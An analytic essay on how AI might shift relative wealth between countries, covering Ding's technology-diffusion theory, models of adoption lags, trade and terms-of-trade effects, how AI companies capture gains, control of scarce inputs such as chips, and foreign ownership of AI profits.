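Ding argues against what he calls leading-sector theory, the view that a state rises by dominating a few fast-growing new industries and collecting the profits of an early monopoly. He thinks these industries are too small to shift the balance between great powers. The large gains come decades later, when a technology has spread through ordinary firms in many industries, and go to the state that spreads it most widely.

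A simple calculation shows why use can matter more than invention. Suppose a technology multiplies the output of the firms that use it by v, and that firms producing a share u of output adopt it. National output then grows by a factor of

1 + u(v − 1)

If the leader has the best version (v = 3) but only a fifth of its economy uses it, its output rises by 40 percent. If the follower has a worse version (v = 2.5) but three fifths of its economy uses it, its output rises by 90 percent. This result depends on the two versions being fairly close. If the leader had v = 100 and the follower v = 10, with the same rates of use, the leader would gain more than three times as much as the follower. Ding's theory therefore fits a world where rivals stay months behind in capability, but would fail if the gap became enormous.

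Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. According to an IMF review (2024), he attributes Britain's rise in the first to the widespread mechanization of industry and the factory system, more than to the cotton and iron industries. In the second, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany led in new fields such as synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to American machine tools and interchangeable parts, which manufacturers of many goods could use. Electricity came too late to explain much of the American rise. Inventors had a working generator by 1871, but industry did not electrify widely until decades later.

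The third industrial revolution is the most useful case for AI because the country that led in the new industries did not overtake the United States. In the 1980s Japan excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the dominant economic power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* explains Ding's view that American firms did more than Japanese firms to bring computers into everyday work, and so raised productivity more.

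He attributes these differences to engineering skills. A firm that buys a steam engine or a computer needs people who can adapt it to the firm's work, redesign that work around it, and repair it. Few of these people have to be brilliant, but a country needs many of them across its industries. Britain had many practical mechanics. The United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and a century later it had a broad pool of programmers and computer scientists.

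Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to benefit from AI, because American computer scientists work throughout the economy. The introduction to ChinaTalk's interview with him, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, notes his finding that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest.

### How well the theory holds up

Three cases are a small sample, and in each the winning country had other advantages. The American case is the most difficult for Ding's argument. In Maddison's figures, the American share of world output rose from 8.8 percent in 1870 to 18.9 percent in 1913, a factor of about 2.1. Its share of world population rose 1.7-fold, while its relative output per person rose only 1.2-fold. Population therefore accounts for more than two thirds of the rise, and better use of machine tools can explain at most part of the rest.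 If Broadberry is right that farming and services mattered more than manufacturing, machine tools explain even less.

Population also complicates the Japanese case, because Japan had about half as many people as the United States and would have needed about twice the American output per person to become the larger economy. It could have used computers as well as any other country and still have fallen short. Ding's explanation works better for the narrower question of why Japanese productivity stopped gaining on American productivity after the 1980s, though Japan's financial crash is a strong competing explanation.

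Skills may be partly a result of growth as well as a cause of it, since rich countries can afford more engineering schools. Applying the skills argument to AI also assumes that AI is the next general-purpose technology and will spread at roughly the pace of earlier ones. Ding acknowledges that forecasting technology is speculative.

Even so, large gains arrive late. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House's economists, reports that much of the American productivity growth of the 1990s came from technological investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. Investments made during the Depression similarly raised productivity in the 1950s and 1960s. If AI followed that schedule, a lead of a few months in inventing it would be tiny compared with differences in how long countries took to use it.

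### Arriving sooner, spreading less

Poor countries get new technologies much sooner than they used to. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri measured when 25 technologies reached 139 countries over about two centuries, and how much each country then used them. According to ChatGDP, they found that the internet reached poor countries about 6 years after rich ones, and personal computers and cellphones took 6 to 8 years.

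But countries now differ more than they used to in how intensively they use a technology after it arrives. Even the smartphone, a fairly cheap consumer good, took about 15 years to reach half the people in sub-Saharan Africa.

Getting a technology late and using it less widely have very different effects on relative wealth. Suppose two countries start equally rich and a technology makes firms four times as productive. If the follower gets it six years late but eventually uses it as widely as the leader, it loses six years of the benefit and then catches up. If it gets the technology on the same day but only a quarter of its economy ever uses it, its output rises 1.75-fold, while the output of a leader that uses it everywhere rises fourfold, so the follower stays less than half as rich as the leader.

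Model releases may be a poor measure of who benefits from AI. A farmer and a bank can download the same chatbot at the same time, but the bank has much more work for it to do.

### Who uses AI now

The countries that build the best AI are not the ones whose people use it most. Microsoft estimated that 28 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, which put the United States 24th in the world. The share was 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates, 61 percent in Singapore, and about 16 percent in China. Microsoft bases these estimates on activity on its own products and adjusts for how common those products are, so they are probably less accurate for China, where people mostly use domestic services.

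Poorer countries lag behind. An IMF paper cited by ChatGDP finds less use of language models there, also from activity on Windows devices.

The number of users is a poor guide to output. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a company that has AI agents do its accounts. To shift national wealth, AI has to take over or speed up paid work, and there are few international statistics on how much it does so. The United States could well have a smaller share of users than Singapore but a larger share of AI-assisted output.

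The clearest effect on national output so far comes from building AI rather than using it. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. The Council compares this with railroad investment, which peaked at 2.6 percent of American GDP in 1854.

The 1.3 percent is compatible with the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on GDP, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years, although the Council suggests that it seems to rule them out. Those forecasts are about what firms will gain from using AI, while the 1.3 percent is spending on data centers and equipment. Building a railroad also counts as output, even if nobody rides it. The Council itself notes that its figure comes before any productivity gains.

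### The White House's case for a second divergence

The Council's argument for a second Great Divergence is a government's case for its own policy, and the paper opens by crediting the Trump administration with laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance". The argument still deserves attention on its merits.

The Council observes that many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones over the past 25 years. AI could reverse this because investment in it is so uneven. Between 2013 and 2024, private investors put more than $470 billion into AI in the United States and about $50 billion in the whole European Union. The Council also notes that Europe's share of world GDP fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025. Much of that decline reflects fast growth elsewhere, and Europeans continued to get richer as their share fell.

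In a study the Council cites, Cristian Alonso and colleagues argue that if AI and robots mostly replace unskilled workers, rich countries gain most, because replacing a worker saves the most money there. Capital then flows from poor countries to rich ones. They estimate that AI would raise American GDP by between 4.7 and 19.5 percent in the long run, with the largest gain if it replaces unskilled labor.

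Most of the Council's other estimates cover either the United States alone or the whole world, so they do not show whether the United States would grow faster than its rivals. If AI raised American GDP by 7 percent and Chinese GDP by 4 percent, the ratio of American to Chinese GDP would rise by less than 3 percent.

The weakest evidence concerns Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Its members grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, against 1.1 percent for the G7, and the Council connects their faster growth with their forward-looking view of technology. But the United States launched the partnership only in December 2025, after that growth had occurred. A group that includes fast-growing economies will also have a high average whatever its members think about AI.

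The Council also considers AI that could do every human task generally beyond the scope of its paper. Its case for a second Great Divergence therefore rests on ordinary AI, which has the smallest estimated effects.

### A model of catch-up after AGI

The ChatGDP post models what happens to countries that adopt transformative AI late, even if they eventually adopt it completely. The Council leaves this case out. The post's author makes grants to speed up growth in poorer countries, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving hosts an interactive version of the model.

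The model uses a version of the task equation by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which machines do a share f of the tasks:

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1−f)

K and L are again machines and workers. The larger f is, the more a country gains by adding machines. Doubling K raises output by 23 percent if f is 0.3, and by 87 percent if f is 0.9. As AI improves, f rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain.

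In the central scenario, the frontier economies, including China and the United States, take 15 years to automate fully. This is a compromise between about 5 years, if the whole economy moved as fast as AI software, and 30 years, if it moved as slowly as it did with earlier technologies. Growth then settles at about 18 percent a year, a figure from Korinek and Suh. Poorer countries follow the same curve 10 years later.

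If b(t) is the extra growth that AI brings to the frontier at time t, the follower's extra growth is b(t − D), where D is the lag. The gap widens for as long as b is rising, because the follower is always on an earlier and slower part of the curve. Once both have finished automating, the frontier has pulled ahead by a total factor of

R = e^(bD)

where b is now the final boost to growth. The length of the takeoff drops out of this result. If full automation adds about 16 percentage points to growth, a ten-year lag leaves the follower with about a fifth of the income it would have had without the lag, which agrees with the figure in the post.

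| Adoption lag | Gap if AI adds 2 points to growth | Gap if AI adds 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| 5 years | 1.11 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 1.22 | 5.0 |

The post estimates that bringing adoption forward by one year for the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China would be worth $42.6 trillion in present value, more than a third of annual world GDP. This estimate assumes full automation, including physical work, so it shows what is at stake in one scenario and is not a forecast. By comparison, the post cites an IMF scenario in which high AI adoption raises GDP in sub-Saharan Africa by about 4 percent over ten years.

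### Why the lag might be long, or never end

Wages are the most important reason for the lag. In an example from ChatGDP, a robot does one worker's job for $50,000 a year in total. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, a worker costs $2,000, so the same robot loses the employer $48,000. If the robot's cost halves every three years, it becomes worth buying in Lilongwe after about 14 years. More generally,

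D = h × log₂(c)

where h is the time in which machine costs halve and c is how many times less favorable the follower's ratio of machine costs to wages is. With costs halving every three years and a tenfold disadvantage, the lag is about 10 years.

Poor countries also pay higher interest rates, and they often lack the reliable electricity and existing factories that make a new robot useful. More of their output comes from farming and mining, while AI is so far much better at office work. The post leaves this last difference out of the model, and including it would make the initial gap larger.

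Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thinks a fixed lag is too optimistic. Many countries never completed earlier industrial revolutions, and some still lack reliable electricity. The few that caught up mostly began by exporting goods made with cheap labor and reinvesting what they earned, and AI that automates low-wage work could prevent other countries from doing the same. The author accepts that persistent problems with infrastructure or institutions could leave poor countries permanently less automated. The evidence on intensity of use would also suggest this, and the comparison with Mali would then be more apt than it is in the model's central scenario.

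The conclusion reverses if robots remain bad at physical work. Poorer countries could then specialize in goods that still require manual labor, and they have many young workers to make them. The author concedes that the argument matters much less in that case.

The model implies a much smaller gap between the United States and China, since it treats both as frontier economies. China is already automating its factories quickly. This is in tension with Ding's view that China is weak at spreading technology, though both could be true, since industrial robots can spread fast through large car and electronics plants while small firms elsewhere change little. China's factories may matter more than America's programmers if AI's main gains come from physical production, but Ding's ranking is more likely to hold if they come from office work.

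### If AI could install itself

Ding's theory rests on a shortage of people who can fit a new technology to a particular workplace. AGI could do that work itself. It could study a company's records, decide which tasks to take over, write software to connect old systems, and train the remaining staff. In an example from the ChatGDP post, a Nigerian chemical plant that cannot find chemical engineers might rent AI to do their work.

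This would weaken Ding's case for the United States in particular. He favors it because it has a broad supply of computer scientists, but programming is among the first skills that AI is automating, so a country with few software engineers would be at less of a disadvantage.

The effect on the gap depends on how much of each country's delay is due to skills. Suppose the leader needs 5 years to put a technology to full use, 3 of them because engineers are scarce, and the follower needs 15 years, 7 of them for the same reason. If AI removes the skills delay everywhere, the leader needs 2 years and the follower 8, so the lag between them falls from 10 years to 6. In the model with a 16-point boost, the final gap shrinks from a factor of 5 to about 2.6, which is still a larger advantage than Britain ever had over its neighbors.

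Expertise alone cannot eliminate the remaining years of delay. American factories took about forty years to convert to electric motors, partly because owners had to replace machinery and rebuild plants. Somebody must still pay for robots and power stations. ChatGDP expresses hope that AI will lower technical barriers but doubts that this will outweigh high capital costs, low wages and poor infrastructure. That doubt seems right for physical work but is less convincing for office work, because a company needs little new equipment, and an AI that cost less than a dollar an hour would be cheaper than even the $2,000 worker in Lilongwe.

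AI that can install itself could also widen the gap if only the leader had it. Human engineers can emigrate or teach others, but whoever runs the model controls the AIs that do engineering work. The supply of skills would then depend on compute and on permission to use the best systems. Open-weight models limit this danger, since an AI some months behind the frontier may be good enough to reorganize a warehouse.

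Governments and workers would also influence how far economies automate. Strict rules against automation in the leading economies could let others catch up, although ChatGDP predicts that competition between the United States, China and Europe will keep such rules weak. Even if rich democracies did hold back, the paper suggests, the Gulf states would be better placed to automate than the poorest countries. They have the money and energy that self-installing AI would still need, and the United Arab Emirates already has more than twice the American rate of AI use, although it invented none of the leading models.

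## Trade, prices and who captures the gains

A country that uses AI throughout its economy will produce more, but its income also depends on the prices it can charge. If the leading country's output of some good grows much faster than everything else, the good becomes cheap and part of the gain goes to its buyers, many of whom live in other states. A country's *terms of trade* are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. If they fall far enough, a country can produce many times more than its rival without becoming richer relative to it.

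### How prices can cancel a lead in output

Suppose the leader makes only software, the follower makes only machinery, and people in both countries want both. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between the two. If software becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to machinery, they buy σ percent more software relative to machinery. The relative price at which the leader can sell its output is therefore

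P_L / P_F = A × (Q_L / Q_F)^(−1/σ)

where Q is the quantity each country makes, P is its price, and A is a constant that reflects tastes. Income is price times quantity, so

Y_L / Y_F = A × (Q_L / Q_F)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose the leader's output rises a hundredfold relative to the follower's:

| σ | Relative price of the leader's good | Leader's relative income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls to 1/10,000 | falls to 1/100 |
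| 1 | falls to 1/100 | does not change |
| 2 | falls to 1/10 | rises 10-fold |
| 2.6 | falls to about 1/6 | rises 17-fold |
| 10 | falls by 37 percent | rises 63-fold |

If the elasticity of substitution between software and other goods (σ) is 1, people spend a fixed share of their income on software whatever its price, so the leader's share of world income stays the same however much software it makes. If σ is below 1, people spend less on software in total as it gets cheaper.

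The leader can fall behind the follower in relative terms and still get richer. In this two-country world, a small rise in the leader's output makes it poorer in absolute terms only if σ is below the follower's share of world income. If the leader starts with a quarter of world income, that threshold is 0.75. If σ is between 0.75 and 1, the leader gets richer but the follower gains even more.

The right σ for AI depends on what AI can do. The earlier model of tasks that resist automation used ρ = −1, which gives σ = 1/(1 − ρ) = 0.5. A leader that sold only automated office work could therefore be in the top row of the table if the world also needed physical work from people elsewhere. If its AI could also do the physical work, buyers could replace foreign labor with the leader's machines, and σ would be much higher.

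### When growth makes a country poorer

Bhagwati (1958), in *Immiserizing Growth*, showed that a growing country can lose in absolute terms only if at least one of two conditions holds. Foreigners must respond to the country's lower prices by handing over fewer of their own goods in exchange, or growth must draw the country's resources away from industries that compete with imports. Even then, a loss is less likely if the country already makes much of what it imports, if its consumers can easily do without imports, and if its producers can easily switch to making the same goods.

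The United States and China are unlikely to be left worse off overall by falling prices for their AI exports, because both make much of what they also import. A small state that relied heavily on selling AI services would be at greater risk.

*Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (Samuelson 2004) gives an example closer to the question of relative wealth. The example has two goods and two countries, an America with 100 workers and a China with 1,000 less productive ones. Everyone spends half of their income on each good, so σ = 1. At first, each country makes 200 units of the good it specializes in and trades half of them, so both consume 100 of each good.

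China, the innovator in this example, then becomes four times as productive in its export good and makes 800 units. The good's price falls to a quarter of its earlier level. Both countries now consume 100 units of the American good and 400 of the Chinese one. Samuelson measures real income by the geometric mean of the two quantities, which doubles from 100 to 200 in each country, even though China made all the improvements.

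If demand is less elastic, China does worse. In one of Samuelson's cases, China's share of world income falls from a half to a fifth, which matches the formula above with σ = 0.5. China's real income would then fall by 36 percent, while America's would rise to about 2.6 times its earlier level.

A government that expected its country's export prices to fall could limit exports to keep prices up. If one private company held back its exports, its domestic competitors would make the sales instead, and prices would still fall.

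### How strong the price effect has been

*The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) presents a theory of growth based on falling export prices. In the model, each machine a country adds produces as much as the last, so without trade, a country that invested more would grow faster permanently and the gaps between countries would widen without limit. With trade, a country that adds machines faster than others has to sell more of the same goods, so their prices fall and each machine earns less. Investment slows until the country grows at the same rate as the rest of the world.

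Countries with better technology or higher saving still end up richer and stay richer, but they stop pulling further ahead. Davidson's hyperbolic curve, in which the larger economy pulls ahead faster and faster, omits export prices.

Acemoglu and Ventura compared countries' growth with changes in their terms of trade between 1965 and 1985 and found no relationship in the raw data. They argue that better technology raises a country's growth and its export prices together, which hides the fall in prices caused by producing more. So they used each country's starting income to isolate the growth that came from building up capital. An extra percentage point of that growth went with a fall of 0.6 percentage points in the terms of trade, which implies a σ of about 2.6. At that value, if a leader's relative output rose a hundredfold, lower export prices would offset most of the gain, but its relative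 income would still rise 17-fold.

This probably overstates how much an AI leader would lose. Much of its growth would come from better technology, and the plain comparison finds no fall in export prices with that kind of growth. Acemoglu and Ventura also note that the spread of incomes across countries was fairly stable from 1960 to 1990 but seems to have widened a great deal in the century before. Countries traded then too, and falling export prices did not stop the industrial countries from pulling away.

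Falling export prices also slow investment only gradually. In the model, a country with exports at 30 percent of GDP and σ at 2.6 closes about 1.1 percent of the gap to its long-run position each year, so halving the gap takes about 60 years. If the world economy grew by 18 percent a year, as in the ChatGDP scenario, halving the gap would take about 23 years by the same formula. Export prices would fall as soon as the extra goods reached the market, but the fall would do little to slow an industrial expansion that took five years.

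Trade also has to be large for prices to do much to limit the wealth gap between countries. Suppose two countries are identical except that a given sum buys 10 percent more machinery in one of them. In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, that country ends up about 1.7 times as rich as the other if exports are 30 percent of GDP, and about 4.6 times as rich if they are 10 percent. With no trade, even a tiny difference in what the sum buys makes the gap grow without limit.

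A fall in export prices hurts a country's power to buy abroad more than its standard of living, because its people also consume goods made at home. If output rises a hundredfold, with σ = 2 and exports at 30 percent of GDP, the leader can buy ten times as many foreign goods, but its people's overall consumption can rise about fiftyfold because most of what they consume is made at home. Comparisons at market exchange rates would miss much of that gain.

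### A leader that can make everything

The argument that falling prices would pass the leader's gains to its trading partners assumes that the leader specializes in one kind of good. The best reply is that an AI that could do all economically valuable work would let the leader make many more kinds, including those it used to import.

New products help because they do not drive down the price of old ones. In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, a country's income relative to the world's is proportional to

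N^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ)

where N is the number of different goods it makes and K is its stock of machines. With σ = 2, a hundredfold increase in K alone raises income tenfold. If the country also makes four times as many kinds of goods, its income rises twentyfold. If it makes a hundred times as many, its income rises a hundredfold, because each good is no more plentiful than before. The leader would therefore gain much more from AI that invents drugs and machines than from AI that produces a glut of existing software.

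A country's relative wealth rises even more when it becomes better at making what its rival exports. In Samuelson's second example, China becomes 16 times as productive in the good in which America specializes. The two countries' relative costs are now the same, so they have no reason to trade. China's real income still rises from 100 to 200 because it is more productive. America loses its gains from trade and its real income falls from 100 to 50, a quarter of China's.

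In this example, the loser cannot fall below what it could produce alone. A real country might do worse for a while if it had closed the factories and lost the skills it would need to produce alone. Samuelson did not conclude that America should put up trade barriers, and warned that a democracy that tries to defend itself with them may only harm itself.

A leading state could still gain from trade even if its AI were better than foreign workers at everything. Suppose the AI is 100 times as productive as foreign workers in design but only 10 times as productive in assembly. As long as compute is limited, the state does better to use it for design and pay foreigners to do the assembly. Trade stops only when the state's advantage is about the same in every kind of work, or when foreign goods cost more to ship than they save.

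AI is still much better at office work than at physical work. The leader would therefore probably pass more of its gains to other countries through trade prices in the early years of AGI than later, when robots could replace its imports. A country that used the early years to build robots might pass on a large share of its gains at first and very little afterward.

### Trade in present-day forecasts

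Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, estimated how ordinary AI might affect incomes through trade. They used studies of how much AI helps with particular tasks, and projections of how many firms will use it, as inputs to a model of 76 economies linked by trade. The model tracks real income as well as output, so it counts a country's gains from cheaper imports and its losses from lower export prices.

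In Filippucci and colleagues' central scenario, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did, and adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person over ten years. Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top of that range, and Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. The difference between the two ends compounds to about 9 percent after ten years, even after trade has spread some of the benefits. In some countries that use little AI, Filippucci and colleagues attribute up to half of the gain to AI used abroad.

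They also asked what would happen to a country that used no AI while every other country did. The median country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, would gain only about 0.03 percentage points a year. Consumers in a country without AI would get cheaper imports, but its producers would lose sales at home and abroad to foreign firms that had cut their prices. These losses were especially large for Ireland and Luxembourg, which are small and very open to trade, and for Britain and Israel, which specialize in services that AI can do.

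A follower therefore cannot count on the leader's low prices to give it a share of the gains. Samuelson's first example differs from this experiment mainly in what the follower sells. A follower benefits if it sells something the leader's AI needs, but loses customers if it sells what the AI produces.

### One AI supplier or several

In an example from Davidson's Forethought essay, American AI systems tell German workers how to use their existing machines to build robots and other new products. The American AI companies and the German manufacturers then have to divide the gains. Davidson thinks a single American company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, while several competing companies might have to leave most of them to the Germans.

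Suppose a factory earns 100 a year without AI and 300 with the best AI, which costs its provider 10 a year to run. A monopolist can charge almost 200, since the factory is still slightly better off than before. If two companies offer equally good AI, each will undercut the other until the price is close to 10. The factory then keeps about 290, and the AI companies make almost no profit.

The usual case lies between these two. Suppose the second-best AI would raise the factory's earnings to 260 and also cost 10 to run. The factory could keep 250 by buying it at cost, so the company with the best AI can charge at most 50. Its profit is 40 out of a total gain of 190, or about a fifth. An AI company can charge only for the difference between its product and the next best one, whoever makes it. If open-weight models stay several months behind the frontier, they limit the leading companies' profits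 even in countries where nobody uses them, because customers could switch.

A monopolist might not capture all the gains either. Factories differ in how much they would gain, and a company that has to charge them all the same price will set it too high for some of them. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and running costs are negligible, the monopolist takes half of the possible gain, its customers keep a quarter, and the last quarter is lost because some factories don't buy. An AI supplier might capture more, because it can see much of what customers use its systems for and could charge each of them according to the value of the work.

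When two American companies compete for German customers, they make the world richer but lower America's share of its wealth. The US government could prevent this by allowing a monopoly or limiting sales abroad. Davidson points out that banning foreign sales would cost American companies a great deal of revenue and could lead their customers to switch to Chinese competitors.

Either way, the factories are in Germany, so their output counts toward German GDP. Davidson expects production to stay spread across countries, because robots built around the world would build the next generation around the world too. How much of the resulting income stays in Germany also depends on who owns the factories.

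### How much innovators usually keep

Innovators have historically kept very little of the value they created. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated their share at about 2.2 percent, using data on productivity and profits in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. In his model, an innovation lowers costs, and the innovator keeps part of the saving as extra profit, which shrinks as competitors catch up and prices fall. He estimated that innovators kept about 7 percent of the gain at first, and that this profit eroded by about 20 percent a year.

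A simplified formula shows how the two numbers combine. If an innovation saves the same amount every year forever, the innovator's share of its total value today is

s = a × d / (d + λ)

where a is the share it keeps at first, λ is the rate at which its profit erodes, and d is the rate at which people discount the future. With a = 7 percent, λ = 20 percent and d = 9 percent, s is about 2.2 percent. Even an innovator that kept everything at first would end up with only 31 percent.

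AI companies' profits erode faster than this, since rivals now match a new model within months. But these companies may start with a larger share of the gain. Very few companies can afford to train the best models, and they run them in their own data centers, so customers never get a copy to take apart. Nordhaus's figure also averages every kind of innovation over half a century, most of which gave nobody a monopoly on anything important. If an AI company kept half of the gain at first and its profit eroded by 20 percent a year, it would end up with about 16 percent.

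Current prices look closer to the low end. In the British government tests described earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost about $15 a task. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled person would need two hours for such a task, at $150 an hour. The customer would save about $285, and Anthropic's revenue would be about 5 percent of the cost of the human work. Its profit would be smaller still. But a company that used AI to do something no employee could do might be willing to pay far more. Investors, who still pay for most of the AI companies' expansion, seem to expect much larger profits than those companies earn now.

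A country's relative wealth depends on who receives the other 98 percent. Suppose AI creates gains of 1,000 a year, and 40 percent of the use is in the leading state. If that state's AI companies keep 2 percent of the gains, it receives 20 in profits and 392 in savings for its users, or 412 in total. If they keep half, it receives 500 in profits and 200 in savings, or 700. The benefit of having invented AI therefore grows with the share that innovators keep. When that share is small, the gains go mostly to the countries that use AI most, as in Ding's theory.

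### Suppliers of scarce inputs

Competition among AI companies benefits their customers only if there is enough AI for everyone. If chips are scarce, customers bid against one another until some drop out, and the price stays high however many AI companies there are. The profit then goes to whoever controls the chips, and AI companies competing for chips will pay the supplier almost everything they expect to earn from using them.

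Several countries each control part of this supply. American companies such as Nvidia design the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. The chips need fast memory, much of it from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. As Forethought notes, no country could make advanced chips by itself without a large temporary loss of productivity.

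Suppose an American AI company, a Taiwanese chipmaker and a Dutch machine maker can together produce services worth 300 a year, and none of them can produce anything without the other two. If they bargain equally well, each gets 100, and two thirds of the value goes abroad. If a second, equally good chipmaker appears, the two chipmakers have to compete on price, so their profit falls toward zero and the American and Dutch companies get about 150 each. A supplier's earnings therefore depend more on how hard it is to replace than on how advanced its work is.

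The Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 essay *AI's Economic Winners* makes the same point about countries. A country may gain from AI by dominating one irreplaceable part of the supply chain, even if it does not benefit broadly from the technology. A country that leads in AI development may fail to win economically if others can cut it off from something it needs.

Trade statistics suggest that the makers of AI's physical inputs are mostly outside the leading state. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (2026) examines 103 categories of goods that AI depends on and puts exports of them at $2.82 trillion in 2023, or 12.4 percent of world exports. More than half came from five economies. China specialized in 66 of the categories and Japan in 64. The United States' share of exports of these goods was about 14 percent smaller than its share of all world exports.

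These figures are imperfect evidence about AI because they include many goods with other uses and leave out software, cloud services and chip designs, which are much of what the United States sells. The goods' share of world exports rose by only about one percentage point between 2007 and 2023, so there was no great AI windfall by 2023. Still, the figures make it plausible that a worldwide rush to build data centers would raise incomes across East Asia.

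Some of that income would go to the follower. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Nvidia relies on China for critical minerals, and that China generates twice as much electricity as the United States. If AI companies bid up the price of minerals and electrical equipment, China earns more from its exports even if its own AI lags. If the income goes to Taiwan or the Netherlands instead, the leader's share of the world economy may fall, but its lead over China does not shrink.

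### Which scarcities AI would remove

A supplier can charge a high price only until buyers find a substitute, and better AI would help them look for one. How long each supplier could keep its price high depends on why its product is scarce.

Some inputs are scarce because few people know how to make them. The clearest example is ASML's machines, which contain a limited amount of ordinary material but rely on decades of accumulated knowledge. An AI that could do the work of ASML's engineers would eventually work out how to build something as good, and might find an easier way to print chips. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether this would take longer than the leader's head start, but neither doubted that it could happen. Suppliers like ASML could therefore become very rich for a few years and then lose most of their bargaining power.

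Several companies know how to make memory and ordinary chips, so the main constraint is often a lack of factories, which take years to build. High prices encourage companies to build at the same time, which can turn a shortage into a glut. AI could speed up the design of new plants and robots could speed up their construction, so the profits from a shortage might disappear sooner than in past booms.

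Electricity would be scarce at first because demand would grow faster than supply. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the International Energy Agency expects that data centers' electricity use could more than double by 2030, with the United States and China responsible for 80 percent of the growth. The shortage need not last long, since sunlight is abundant and robots could build solar panels and batteries cheaply. But permits and local opposition, which better engineering would not fix, could keep power scarce in some places long after the equipment had become cheap.

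Both kinds of scarcity apply to minerals. AI could help other countries learn to refine minerals, design products that need less of them or find new deposits, but it could not move a deposit from one country to another. A country whose position rests on refining skill would probably lose that position, while one that owns most of the easily reached ore might do better as machines multiplied and needed more metal.

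The formula from the start of this section applies to inputs as well as to countries. Suppose AI services increase a hundredfold while the supply of land and ore stays fixed. If σ between them is 0.5, the ratio of AI suppliers' income to landowners' income falls to a hundredth of its former level. If AI can find substitutes for scarce materials, σ is higher and AI suppliers keep much more.

The leading state would have its best chance to gain from prices while its AI was much better than the next best and the state could already replace most of its imports. If AI instead became cheap everywhere before robots did, more of the gains would go to manufacturers and owners of scarce inputs, most of whom are outside any one state.

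## Who owns the gains, and how they are shared

A company's profit belongs to its shareholders, and many of them live in other countries. A state can therefore have the world's most profitable AI companies while much of their profit goes to foreigners.

Suppose the leader's GDP is 200 and the follower's is 100, and 80 of the leader's 200 is profit earned by AI companies. If the follower's residents own half of those companies, they receive 40 a year. The leader's national income is then 160 and the follower's is 140, so the leader produces twice as much but has only 14 percent more income. If the leader's residents instead own all the AI companies, plus factories in the follower's territory that earn 30, their income is 230 and the follower's is 70. The leader's output is still twice the follower's, but its income is more than three times as large.

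### One dollar of AI profit

An American AI company that earns one dollar before tax, bonuses and share awards might give 10 cents to employees and pay about 19 cents in federal corporate tax, which is 21 percent of the rest. It might then pay 11 cents in dividends and reinvest the other 60. These proportions are illustrative, but there are official data on how much of American business foreigners own.

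The U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026) puts foreign holdings of American equities at $19.9 trillion in June 2025, or 18 percent of the total, up from 11 percent in 2008. Rosenthal and Mucciolo's *Who's Left to Tax?*, written for the Tax Policy Center, puts the foreign share at 42 percent at the end of 2022, and at 34 percent for publicly traded stock alone. The Treasury's figure for mid-2022 was 17 percent, so the difference in dates does not explain the gap. Much of the gap probably arises because the Treasury survey leaves out foreign parent companies' stakes in American subsidiaries, and because its total counts stocks held by investment funds twice by also including shares in the funds.

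| Where the dollar goes (cents) | Foreigners own 18% | Foreigners own 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10 | 10 |
| Treasury | 19 | 19 |
| Dividends to Americans | 9 | 6 |
| Dividends to foreigners | 2 | 5 |
| Reinvested for American owners | 49 | 35 |
| Reinvested for foreign owners | 11 | 25 |

Foreigners get between 13 and 30 cents, mostly as a claim on reinvested profit. National accounts miss most of that claim because statisticians count the profit a company keeps as American income, including the part that belongs to foreigners with small stakes. Those foreigners gain through higher share prices. In the year to June 2025, rising prices added $2.2 trillion to the value of their American shares, according to the U.S. Treasury. As long as AI companies reinvest most of what they earn, official figures will overstate how much of the gain stays in the United States.

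The treasury may get less than 19 cents. Rosenthal and Mucciolo note that American corporations pay much less tax on their profits than they did 60 years ago, largely because rates have fallen and companies shift profits to foreign entities. Taxing shareholders would recover only part of the loss, because 27 percent of American stock is in taxable accounts and foreigners mostly pay no American tax on their capital gains.

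If the company spends the reinvested 60 cents on a data center in Abu Dhabi, the data center adds to the GDP of the United Arab Emirates and not to America's.

### Which foreigners, and what they own

Very little of the money goes to China. Residents of mainland China held $344 billion of American equities in June 2025, about 0.3 percent of the total. The Cayman Islands, Canada and Britain each held around $2.1 trillion. The survey behind these figures counts holdings by the holder's place of residence, so shares that a Chinese investor owns through a Cayman fund are counted as Cayman holdings. But even if Chinese investors owned half of the Cayman holdings, China's share would be only about 1.3 percent. Foreign ownership therefore reduces America's share of world income but hardly affects its lead over China.

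About 70 percent of China's long-term American securities are bonds, which pay the same interest however much AI companies earn. Foreigners as a whole have moved toward shares, which rose from 23 percent of their American holdings in 2009 to 56 percent in 2025.

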